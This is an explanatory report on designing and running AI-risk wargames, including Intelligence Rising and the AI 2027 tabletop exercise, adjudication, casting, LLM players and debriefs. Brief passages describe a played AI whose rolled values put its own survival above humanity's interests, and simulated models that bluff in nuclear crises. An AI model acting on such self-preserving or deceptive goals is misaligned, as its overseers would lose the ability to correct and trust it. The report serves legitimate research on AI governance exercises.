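At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or AI governance. In at least ten games, people already working in those fields made up more than half of the group. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. Five larger games, with 20 to 60 players, took place at effective altruism conferences.

Players' backgrounds affected what they paid attention to. Those with technical training often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business thought more about governance or markets. Players on government teams often struggled to devise inventive regulation. The facilitators took this as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early, but it might also mean that too few of these players had written regulations before.

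Role-play was harder to judge. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many seemed more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The facilitators were not sure that the more confident performances were more accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one after an in-game election.

These difficulties weaken the study's conclusions that China acts fairly consistently to reduce the risk from AI and that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tends to end badly for the world. A mostly Western group's idea of a cautious Chinese government is not evidence of how the real one would behave. An adjudicator who knew Chinese politics could at least have asked whether a move was plausible before ruling on whether it worked.

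### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the story *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), covers a much shorter period than Intelligence Rising. A notice for a July 2026 session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* (Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance), describes a version that starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Participants play the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months.

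The facilitator, whose role in the game is "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. The facilitator also decides which outcomes are uncertain enough to roll for, so a plan that the facilitator thinks will obviously fail never gets a roll.

A wargame's designer also makes important assumptions before anyone moves. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen people and a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. AI improved at the pace in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did elsewhere. Adler played the AI, whose values were set by a dice roll at the start. It would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. The designer has to choose the possible values and how likely each one is. If four faces of a six-sided die give the AI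 dangerous goals, two-thirds of games will begin with a dangerous AI, and the number of disasters will partly reflect that choice.

Adler also points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's. To correct for this, the facilitator has to guess how much better a superhuman plan would work, and experience in AI research or government is little help with that.

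The exercise and *AI 2027* also influenced each other. The story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. If a later exercise uses the story's pace of progress and ends similarly, that does little to confirm the story.

The organisers' view of the right pace changed during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, events that take three months in the story would take more than four and a half, giving governments more time to react.

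Their timelines then became much shorter. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They calculated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even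 their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

By these forecasts, the January 2028 starting point is rather late, since AI would probably be more capable by then than the exercise assumes. The organisers may be right, and they deserve credit for publishing their forecasts and revising them when new evidence arrived. But a facilitator from the project could have ruled quite differently on the same moves in the same exercise in February and in November, so a report on an exercise should state which forecast the facilitator used.

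A participant also described rushed rulings in the discussion under *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. They compared an AI Futures Project game of more than six hours with a similar game that took an hour and a half, and had learned about as much from the shorter one. In both, they wished they could trust the response to players' creative strategies, but that response seemed limited by "the Game Master's time to make quick ad-hoc calls". This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the pace of eight rulings in half an hour.

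### One theft under two adjudicators

Suppose that in the second round of a game, the Chinese team secretly tries to copy the weights of an American company's best model. The game uses the dice rules from Intelligence Rising, which give each die a one-in-three chance of success. The adjudicators and their figures are invented.

Anna thinks no company can keep out a determined state. Lifland and colleagues make the milder claim that if companies soon build an AI able to replace top researchers, China could probably steal its training method and might also get the weights. Anna rolls four dice for the theft and requires at least one success. All four fail with probability (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20, so the theft has about an 80% chance of succeeding.

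In *AI 2027*, the weights take up several terabytes. Ben thinks spies could get into the company's network but would struggle to get such a large file out. He rolls two dice and requires both to succeed, which has a probability of (1/3)² ≈ 0.11.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 4 | 2 |
| Successes needed | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that one attempt works | 80% | 11% |
| Chance that at least one of three attempts works | 99% | 30% |

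If the first two dice show 3 and 5, the theft has already worked under Anna's ruling, because one success is enough, but it has failed under Ben's.

In Anna's game, the Chinese team has now caught up, and the Americans spend the next round discussing retaliation and whether the government should take over the company's security. In Ben's, the Chinese team is still behind and proposes a treaty, or threatens Taiwan's chip factories. The players may behave sensibly in both games. Anna could report that a lead in AI never lasts, and Ben that being behind makes a country either cooperative or dangerous, even though neither game provided any evidence about whether the theft would work.

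If Anna and Ben explain themselves, they may find that they disagree about less than it seems:

| | Spies get into the network | They copy the file without being stopped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ben | 80% | 15% | 12% |

They nearly agree about the break-in, so almost all of the difference comes from the second step. Someone who monitors data leaving a large data centre could tell them much more about that step than another expert on Chinese politics could.

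### Making a game less dependent on one person's beliefs

The easiest remedy is to set the odds of common moves before the session. The records of Intelligence Rising show which moves players are likely to try, including stealing weights, nationalising a company, blockading Taiwan and secretly breaking a treaty. An organiser could ask five or six specialists for private estimates of the odds for ten such moves and give the adjudicator the results. The adjudicator would still have to improvise when a player tried something new, but would have more time to do it.

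For more important games, the organiser can separate adjudication from facilitation. Military wargamers use a "white cell", one or more people assigned to adjudicate. *Strategic Insights* recommends one when a game needs objectivity or when players might doubt the facilitator's rulings. Full-scale wargames often need a large white cell and can take a year to plan, but a half-day AI game might need only three people, with experience of computer security, AI research and government. They should each write down a probability before discussing it, as panellists do in an IDEA elicitation, so that the most senior person does not settle every question.

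A panel helps less if its members all think alike. Intelligence Rising's facilitators recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks, and they admit this limited diversity. An organiser who expects rapid AI progress and easy theft should recruit a second adjudicator who doubts both. This person need not attend the game, but could read a record of it afterwards and mark each ruling they would have made differently. If they would have changed three rulings out of 40, and none of the three affected who was ahead, readers can have more confidence in the result.

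That kind of review requires written reasons. For each contested move, a note-taker can record the probability, the main reason for it and the roll in a line or two. They should do this during play, because facilitators who had just spent hours running Intelligence Rising usually did not complete a form afterwards, and they would have found it even harder to remember the reasons for their rulings.

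When two adjudicators still disagree, it is more useful to play on from the theft twice, once assuming that it worked and once assuming that it failed, than to average their estimates. The average for Anna and Ben would be about 46%, which neither believes, and one roll would still send the game down a single path. If the American team puts the company under government control in both runs, that decision did not depend on the disputed ruling. If it does so only after a successful theft, the report should say so. The second run needs new players because the first group already knows what happened. New players may choose differently for reasons unrelated to the ruling, so an organiser would need several groups on each path to be confident about the cause.

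The same method works for the pace of AI progress. One group could play the AI Futures Project's exercise at the speed in *AI 2027*, and another at two-thirds of that speed. A plan that works only in the slower game depends on time that governments may not have.

Few organisers can run an exercise many times with people, but software can do some of the repetitions. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a multi-player version of Hogan and Brennen's language-model software. An organiser could use it to replay the theft hundreds of times under Anna's odds and then under Ben's, and see which later events change.

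A language model adjudicating a wargame, however, has absorbed assumptions about theft and governments from its training data. It may apply them in every run, so hundreds of identical rulings could all contain the same mistake. Software replays are best for finding the rulings that matter most, so that the organiser can spend the specialists' time on those.

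## Choosing the players in a wargame

The players in a wargame choose which moves to try, and adjudicators decide what each move achieves. In a series of experiments, students who acted out a conflict correctly predicted its outcome about twice as often as experts who only thought about it. Former officials seem the obvious choice to play governments, but these results suggest they may not be necessary.

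### Predicting how eight real conflicts ended

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested several ways to predict what people will decide in a conflict, using eight real cases with the names disguised. In one, from 1975, Syria had dammed the Euphrates and started to fill the reservoir. Iraq depended on the river, and both countries had massed troops on their border. Other cases included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover, and a protest by artists who wanted public money. Participants read a description of the conflict and chose the most likely decision from three to six options.

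Some students used only their own judgment. Experts did the same by email, mostly on conflicts in their own field. Industrial relations specialists, for example, received the disputes between employers and staff. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people with competing interests behave, also responded.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how other students acted out the conflicts. Each student received one role and read it before reading about the conflict. The students then formed groups, put on name badges and negotiated, usually for up to an hour. In the nurses' dispute, two managers faced two union representatives, and a mediator stepped in if they had no deal after 30 minutes. The group's decision counted as its forecast. If time ran out first, players wrote down what they thought the group would have decided.

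The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts. The experts' results come from *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), and the rest come from *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005).

| Conflict | Random guess | Students, judgment only | Experts, judgment only | Game theorists | Students in roles |
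|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| Footballers' pay | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
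| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

The experts did little better than guessing. Those with less than five years' experience of managing conflicts were right 36% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people expected these results. Before giving talks on the subject, the researchers asked their audiences to guess how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and only 40% for students playing roles.

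Experts did better with a procedure that made them compare the new conflict with similar past ones. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to name similar past conflicts, rate how closely each resembled the new one, and match each outcome to one of the options listed for the new conflict. An administrator turned these answers into a forecast. The forecasts were right 46% of the time. They were right 60% of the time, almost as often as those of the students in roles, when the experts could name at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. An organiser who has recruited an investigator of trade-secret thefts should therefore ask for similar past cases before asking for a prediction.

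### Why acting out a conflict might beat knowing about it

In a conflict, each side reacts to the other, so a forecaster has to guess every reaction. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, suggests that experts struggle to think these sequences through. The chance of a mistake grows with each reaction, so an expert with a 75% chance of guessing each of four reactions correctly has only about a 32% chance of getting all four right. Players in a wargame don't have to guess how the other side will reply, because other people play that side and respond to them.

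Roles also change how people interpret the same facts. In one experiment that Armstrong cites, people made very different forecasts from identical data depending on whether their role was "cost analyst" or "market analyst". In another, 47 pairs of people read their roles before the description of a legal case and 47 pairs read them afterwards, and the two groups' negotiations ended differently. An organiser should therefore hand out the roles before describing the scenario.

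Merely imagining the other side's position does not seem to help people predict its decisions. In *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates thought about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, then predicted its decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, where chance was 28%. Groups of novices who acted out the conflicts were right 60% of the time. This is the best evidence that the benefit comes from interaction, because both methods asked people to consider the roles.

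### How far the result carries over to AI

If role-players and game theorists were equally good, the role-players would do better in all eight conflicts only once in 256 tries. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it may partly reflect the choice of conflicts. Armstrong acknowledges that researchers may pick past cases because they ended surprisingly, which makes experts look bad. The table shows signs of this. Everyone who only thought about the artists' protest did worse than guessing, and none of the experts predicted how the takeover would end. But surprising endings cannot explain the whole gap. In the five conflicts where experts beat guessing, they were right 46% of the time on average, compared with 73% for students playing roles.

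The lists of options may also have helped. Researchers wrote most of them after the conflicts were over, so they could include something close to the true outcome. An organiser preparing for a future theft of model weights can't do that. Even so, when Green asked five people to compare the options with the actual outcomes, in three of the eight conflicts most of them thought no option matched completely. They also rated each option's usefulness as a forecast from 0 to 10. The role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' 4.3, while random choices would have averaged 4.1.

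A more serious weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from one small group of researchers. In 2005 Green knew of no comparison of these methods except his own and Armstrong's, and they also ran the later test with nine conflicts. Until other researchers repeat the experiments with new conflicts, the 62% result is promising but not established.

Most of the conflicts were also about pay or business. Only the Euphrates dispute was between states, and it gave the role-players their smallest lead over the game theorists. The role-players got nine of ten forecasts right, and the game theorists got six of eight. None of the conflicts required much technical knowledge. Students can understand a strike from a short briefing, but they may not know whether a company could detect a copied AI model.

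Armstrong expects role-playing to work best when two parties are in conflict. With many parties, he found no advantage over a simpler method. Students at Washington and Lee University hold mock party conventions to predict presidential nominees. From 1936, when opinion polls became available, to 1984, the students were right eight times out of 12, as often as the polls. Many AI wargames have four or more teams, so they are further from the conditions in which role-playing did well.

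Interaction matters less when one party decides alone. Green's first set of conflicts included a drug company's board deciding what to do about one of its products. Consumers were affected, but nobody played them. Game theorists were right in 84% of their forecasts and role-players in 76%. Green left this case out of the later comparison because the parties did not interact. On this evidence, an organiser who wants to know whether an AI company's board will delay a release may gain little from role-playing the board meeting.

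The experiments compared acting out a conflict with thinking about it, and hardly tested whether experts make better players than students. For the nurses' dispute, Green cast two groups of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group reached a deal in an hour and a half, but both correctly said what the deal would have been. Sixteen of the 20 student groups were right. In the steel case, it made no clear difference to cast "natural leaders" as chair and people good at quantitative analysis in the finance or planning roles. Five of eight such groups were right, compared with five of nine groups cast at random. These samples are tiny, but a 1977 review of political role-playing that Armstrong cites also found similar results with experts and novices. He advises organisers to cast people who resemble the real decision-makers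 if that is inexpensive, and otherwise to accept a rough likeness.

### Whether officials choose differently from other people

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and ordinary people. In such an experiment, half of each group might read that a rival state had stolen an AI model, and the other half that an ally had. Researchers can then check whether the change affects elites' answers as much as ordinary people's. Kertzer compared 162 such effects, and in 88% of them the two groups did not differ significantly.

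That finding offers organisers who can't recruit officials less reassurance than it seems to. In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) set aside 23 effects that were not proper tests of a political decision or attitude. Of the other 139, only 28 were statistically significant among the public and only 30 among elites. Two groups will react alike to a change in the story that affects neither of them. Where the change clearly affected both groups, the size or direction of the effect differed in 63% of cases.

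The similarity between the groups' choices is more convincing. Among people who had read the unaltered version of each story, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of about 0.87 between the average answers of elites and the public. Exceptions include a 2006 study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, in which the two groups made very different decisions about a foreign policy problem. But in five newer experiments, Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power.

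Kertzer also compared the two groups' answers to foreign policy surveys between 1975 and 2018. The answers were much more similar once he adjusted for demographic differences. If an organiser can't get a deputy minister, a professional of a similar age and education may therefore be a better substitute than a student.

These studies mostly measure what people prefer, but officials also bring knowledge of who has to sign an order, which agency will object, and how long the lawyers will take. If a game depends on such details, somebody has to know them, though that person could write the briefing or advise the adjudicator instead of playing.

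### National security experts in a crisis over Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments with expert players. The 214 participants had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research, and they played in 48 teams as senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and the group's commander wants to use a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire without human approval.

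On the first move, teams recommended when the ships should fire and how much control to give the AI. Some teams read that the AI assessed threats correctly 70% to 85% of the time, and others read 95% to 99%. The researchers also varied how well the crew had trained with it. On the second move, the president had used the AI regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese fishermen. China then either called for calm or moved to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and the team planned a response.

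China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the researchers detected no effect from the AI's accuracy or the crew's training. Perhaps the players distrusted the AI at either level of accuracy, or did not know how to interpret the figures. With only 48 teams, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The organiser of a similar game could put an AI engineer on half the teams to see whether those teams pay more attention to how well the system works.

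Teams that chose aggressive actions on the first move were more likely to do so on the second (94%) than teams that started with de-escalation (65%). Both figures overstate how warlike the players were, because the researchers counted gathering intelligence and deterring an attack as aggressive. But the difference between them is a good reason to run a game with several teams. If only one team plays and it happens to be hawkish, a sponsor could wrongly conclude that the crisis itself led to the aggressive choices.

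The study had no novice teams, so it does not show whether experts play differently from novices. The researchers recorded each player's expertise, age, gender and education, but they tested the effect of background only on players simulated by language models. Background made no significant difference in those tests, even when the researchers described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". This result applies only to the models and does not show that the background of human players is unimportant.

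### Language models as players

The models in that study are now old, and their results are mainly useful as history. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the teams on only 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models did not choose more like humans. A single model wrote the whole discussion for each team, and its imaginary officials hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony".

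*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Two models chose their moves at the same time, from options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also bluff by signaling one thing and doing another. These games are much closer to a real contest than having a single model write every player's part. But because the models played only each other, the games can't show whether officials would have made the same choices.

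The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, have had more success with distinct characters. Their software, Snow Globe, can play past foreign leaders, based on descriptions of the leaders' politics and decision-making from public sources such as Wikipedia. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, these personas can considerably change the course of a game. Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomacy whatever its persona's goals. GPT-3.5 did so less, and larger models generally kept to their characters better.

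A persona that stays in character isn't evidence of how the real person would behave. A simulated Chinese leader based on an encyclopedia article will probably behave as an encyclopedia reader would expect. That could be enough for a rehearsal, where human players need an opponent who answers quickly. To use the persona for prediction, an organiser would first need to test it on decisions the leader has made that were not in the model's training data or prompt.

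### Casting for prediction

An organiser who wants to predict behaviour needs many groups more than distinguished players, because single sessions are unreliable. Individual role-plays of Green's eight conflicts were wrong 38% of the time, but the most common decision for each conflict was right in seven of the eight. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half of them with a second version of the briefing in case the wording of the first steers people.

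Suppose the organiser wants to know whether an AI company will report a theft of model weights to the government within a day. Two people could play the company and two the government, so ten sessions would need 40 players. In 2002 Green estimated that an experienced person needs about 40 hours to write a good description of a conflict. Ten student role-plays with six players each would add the equivalent of only about ten hours of an expert's time, as would asking ten experts for their opinions. The organiser should therefore spend most of the money for subject knowledge on the briefing, which must explain what the company can detect, what the law requires, and what each side knows.

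The main danger is that players follow their own views instead of those of the people they represent. A student who distrusts big companies may, when playing a chief executive, have the company confess at once, or lie, for reasons that would not occur to the real executive. Former officials can do the same if they use the game to argue for a policy they have always wanted. Armstrong notes that telling players to act as they would can produce quite different outcomes from telling them to act as the real person would, and nobody knows which instruction gives better predictions. He suggests running some sessions each way and trusting the forecast less if the results differ.

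If four out of five sessions end in a strike, Armstrong would put the chance of a strike at 80%. The experiments did not test whether such percentages are well calibrated, so an organiser should report only how many groups made each decision.

Using the real decision-makers does not solve the problem, because they may not know how they would react to something unprecedented and may not want to reveal their intentions. For example, the chief executive of an AI company, playing in front of government officials, has good reason to report the theft promptly in the game, even if they might delay in a real crisis.

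### Casting for new options

If the aim is to find options, as in Bartels's innovation games, the players should know different things, and at least one should know what AI can do. A wargame on AI and animal welfare, held in Warsaw in September 2025, shows why. Sentient Futures, which promotes the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for it and invited 19 leaders of the animal movement. They played governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders, campaigners and the media, with roles that suited their expertise.

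The players came up with some unusual ideas. In one, vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the company had AI that could replace them. But several teams tried to transfer specialised AI tools to unrelated tasks, such as targeting advertising at potential supporters with software made for developing meat substitutes. An AI specialist on each team could have told them whether that was realistic.

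The game is much weaker as a prediction. People from the animal movement played every part, so it mostly shows how they expect governments and meat producers to behave. Intelligence Rising had a similar problem with Western players in Chinese roles. In the first round of the animal game, the US government banned meat grown from animal cells, and by the end the United States and China were close to war. An earlier version also ended in escalation between the two powers, but both versions were based on the same exercise about an AI race. Sentient Futures did not intend the game as a prediction and warns that it was only as good as the players' ability to model their characters.

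AI assistants may also help players think of options. In April 2025, six people played a Snow Globe game in which each could choose assistants with different temperaments, such as a "pacifist", an "aggressor" or a "strategist". Three-quarters said their assistant had suggested an option they had not considered, though probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All who answered also thought their assistant seemed accurate, but only one player, who had much more experience with AI, asked an assistant for its sources. Someone who knows the subject still has to remove the bad suggestions.

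### Casting for training

If the aim is to train the people who would make the decisions, those people have to play. Stand-ins may reach the same decision as a minister would, but the minister will not have practised making it. The Warsaw game did well by this standard. The participants who played animal charities run or advise such organisations in real life, and they found that they had no strategy ready for rapid AI progress. One said the game had convinced them that the movement's window of opportunity was closing quickly. That may be true, but the designers had chosen how fast AI would progress in the game.

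Rank is a particular problem when colleagues train together. A junior official who thinks the minister is making a mistake may keep quiet because they will still have to work together after the exercise, and the group then practises agreeing with the minister. An organiser can reduce this by putting the minister on the opposing team, or by having a deputy play the minister while the minister plays an adviser. Having outsiders play the other departments also helps, since their careers don't depend on anyone in the room.

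Even the right players may reject what they see. In 1999 executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of rival generators to find out how a new market would work. They ignored the result because the rivals' behaviour in the game was so different from what they expected. A manager later told Green that the game had "already foretold the future" and that the company had suffered for ignoring it. This is one person's recollection, and games that managers were right to ignore are less likely to be written about. Still, an organiser who expects disbelief could run several sessions with stand-ins first. If eight of ten groups hid a theft from the government, executives who were sure that nobody would do so would have to explain what those eight groups got wrong.

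## Leading the discussion and the debrief

An organiser can recruit the right people and still not learn what they know, because a fact only one person knows may never come up in discussion. Drawing out such facts is probably the most useful thing a facilitator can do during an exercise. There is much weaker evidence that facilitators help in the debrief, when participants discuss what happened and why.

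### Facts that only one person has

Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" experiments. They divide the evidence among the members of a group so that the members can find the right answer only by pooling what they know. They give some facts to everyone, and these often make a wrong answer look attractive. They give each of the other facts to only one member.

Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, tested 24 medical teams, each with two junior doctors and a medical student. Each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient, then the team met to diagnose the case. Teams mentioned facts shown on all three tapes significantly more often than facts shown on only one. They also made significantly more wrong diagnoses when each crucial fact was on only one tape.

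The same thing could easily happen in an AI exercise. Suppose three people have to work out who stole a company's model weights, and the suspects are an employee and a software supplier.

| Fact | Who knows it | Main suspect it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employee copied many files last week | Everyone | Employee |
| 2. That employee has accepted a job at a rival company | Everyone | Employee |
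| 3. The employee often works alone at night | Everyone | Employee |
| 4. None of the copied files contained weights | Security engineer | Supplier |
| 5. The supplier's software sent out several terabytes on the night of the theft | Operations manager | Supplier |
| 6. Another of the supplier's customers lost data in the same way | Government official | Supplier |

Each of the three people arrives with four facts, three of which point to the employee. If the facilitator begins by asking whom they suspect, they will probably all name the employee. But once they share all six facts, the supplier is clearly the better suspect.

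Suppose each of three people has a 40% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. A fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% chance of coming up, because it is missed only if all three leave it out. A fact that only one person knows has a 40% chance, and the chance that three such facts all come up is only 0.4³ ≈ 6%. If the facilitator asks each person in turn for something the others may not know, and this raises the 40% to 80%, the chance of hearing all three facts rises to 0.8³ ≈ 51%.

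These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much a simple question could help. A facilitator can ask it without knowing anything about computer security. However, somebody has to notice that fact 4 removes the main reason for suspecting the employee, and a group of generalists could miss that.

### Telling the group who knows what

Stasser and colleagues (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery. Each member read a version with only some of the crucial clues, but together the group had them all. When the researchers told the group who had extra information about each suspect, members mentioned more of the clues that only one of them had, and the group was more likely to identify the murderer. Just warning individual members that they would receive more information about a particular suspect did not help. The benefit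 seems to come from everyone knowing whom to ask.

In an experiment described on Social Science Space, one member of each group had more information than the others about a fictional company. Groups discussed information unique to one member much more thoroughly when a majority knew beforehand who the better-informed member was than when half or fewer knew.

Adding an expert does not seem to make other people share more. In *The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion*, Franz and Larson (2002) compared groups with an expert who was identified to the group, groups with an unidentified expert, and groups with no expert. The experts contributed more information than other members, especially when the group knew who they were, but the researchers found no sign that experts led anyone else to contribute more. An organiser who adds a famous AI researcher to a workshop may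 therefore hear a lot from the researcher without getting more from the other participants.

A facilitator can apply these findings in the first five minutes by telling the group what each person knows. Job titles are too vague for this, so the facilitator should say, for example, that the security engineer has read the logs of copied files and the operations manager deals with the supplier. In a role-play, the organiser knows who has which facts because they wrote the briefings. Before a scenario workshop, the facilitator could phone each participant and ask what they know that the others probably don't.

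These experiments had planted facts and a correct answer, so the findings should apply well to questions such as how a theft happened. They should apply less well to whether AI will escape human control, where specialists often know the same facts and interpret them differently.

### How leaders affect what a group discusses

Leaders can keep a fact in the discussion by repeating it after someone mentions it. In *Diagnosing groups* (1996), Larson, Christensen and colleagues gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases, with some facts known to only one member. Team leaders repeated much more information than other members, and the rate at which they repeated facts that had come from a single member rose steadily over time.

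*Diagnosing groups*, a second paper by Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), found that leaders also asked more questions. Teams made more accurate diagnoses when members shared more of the facts that only one of them had. Repeating facts affected the bias in a team's diagnoses but not their accuracy, so a leader who keeps returning to one fact may push the group towards an answer without making it more likely to be right. A facilitator could instead write each new fact once on a board that everyone can see.

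Leaders who invite other people's views seem to get more information into the discussion than directive leaders do, according to *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz, 1998). Directive leaders, however, were more likely to repeat information that had come up. The effect of leadership style on the quality of the decision depended on what the leader already knew.

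The best way to lead may also depend on how familiar the problem is. *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?* (Post, De Smet and colleagues, 2022) reports randomised experiments in which 72 teams managed simulated crises. Teams whose leaders invited contributions made more accurate decisions in unfamiliar crises. In familiar ones, teams with directive leaders were more accurate and faster. Most AI crises would be unfamiliar to everyone in the room, so the leader should usually ask for views before giving any. A security team practising its response to an ordinary break-in might do better with a directive leader.

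The leaders in these experiments belonged to the team and helped make its decisions. The results therefore apply most directly to players who lead the discussion, such as the simulated National Security Advisor in RAND's exercises. An organiser who can't afford a professional facilitator could spend ten minutes teaching that player to ask everyone for facts before proposing a response.

Another technique is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. The paper recommends the technique only for teams that are used to constructive criticism. A devil's advocate could suit a one-day workshop of outside specialists better than a ministry whose staff must carry out the decision together.

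### Whether the debrief needs a facilitator

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples covering 2,136 people or teams. More than half of the samples were medical. The debriefs lasted about 18 minutes on average. A session counted as a debrief only if participants worked out some of the lessons themselves, which excluded sessions where a coach simply told people how to improve.

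The researchers measured the benefit with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. The average d was 0.67, so a typical person or team with a debrief did better than about 75% of those without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, but the figure matches the rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not a 25% increase in scores.

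| Type of debrief | Samples | d | d without the three largest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Not stated | 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Debriefs with a facilitator appear three times as effective as those without, but only two samples, totaling 53 people or teams, had no facilitator. Leaving out the three largest results, all from debriefs with a facilitator, reduces the gap in effect size from 0.50 to 0.28. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli themselves consider the evidence on facilitation inconclusive.

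A larger review, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect size (d) of 0.79. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for US child welfare agencies, the review found that debriefs about a team's performance worked better when the team led them itself, while debriefs about an individual's performance worked better when an expert in the subject did. It did not matter how structured the debrief was. Most AI exercises involve teams, so this is a good reason not to pay someone just to lead the debrief.

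Medical schools have compared the two approaches more directly, partly because instructors are expensive. In *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education* (2024), Kumar and Somerville reviewed 18 studies with 2,459 learners, mostly nursing students. They concluded that learner-led debriefs were better than none, and could be as good as facilitator-led ones when the learners were postgraduates or had done debriefs before. Many participants in AI exercises are at least as experienced as those learners.

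Several of the individual trials show no advantage for instructors:

- Na and Roh had 55 nursing students treat a simulated patient, hold a debrief and repeat the case. Both groups improved, and observers' ratings did not differ significantly between students who had an instructor and those who did not.
- Oikawa and colleagues ran four rounds of simulation with 57 new doctors in Hawaii. Those who led their own debriefs rated their team's performance higher (14.5) than those with a facilitator did (13.3).
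- In the pilot trial *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points out of 10 with a facilitator and 1.4 without.

Small trials can easily miss a real difference. A trial would need about 200 people or teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.28 in the table. The results of the virtual reality trial are consistent with a facilitator doing anything from adding 0.7 points to the improvement in teamwork to taking away 1.1. Facilitators may therefore help somewhat, but organisers have little evidence to justify paying much for one.

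The self-led groups had some help, however. Those in the Hawaiian trial used a checklist, and Na and Roh's students followed a set framework. Someone with debriefing experience may have to write these materials, but one person can write them for dozens of sessions.

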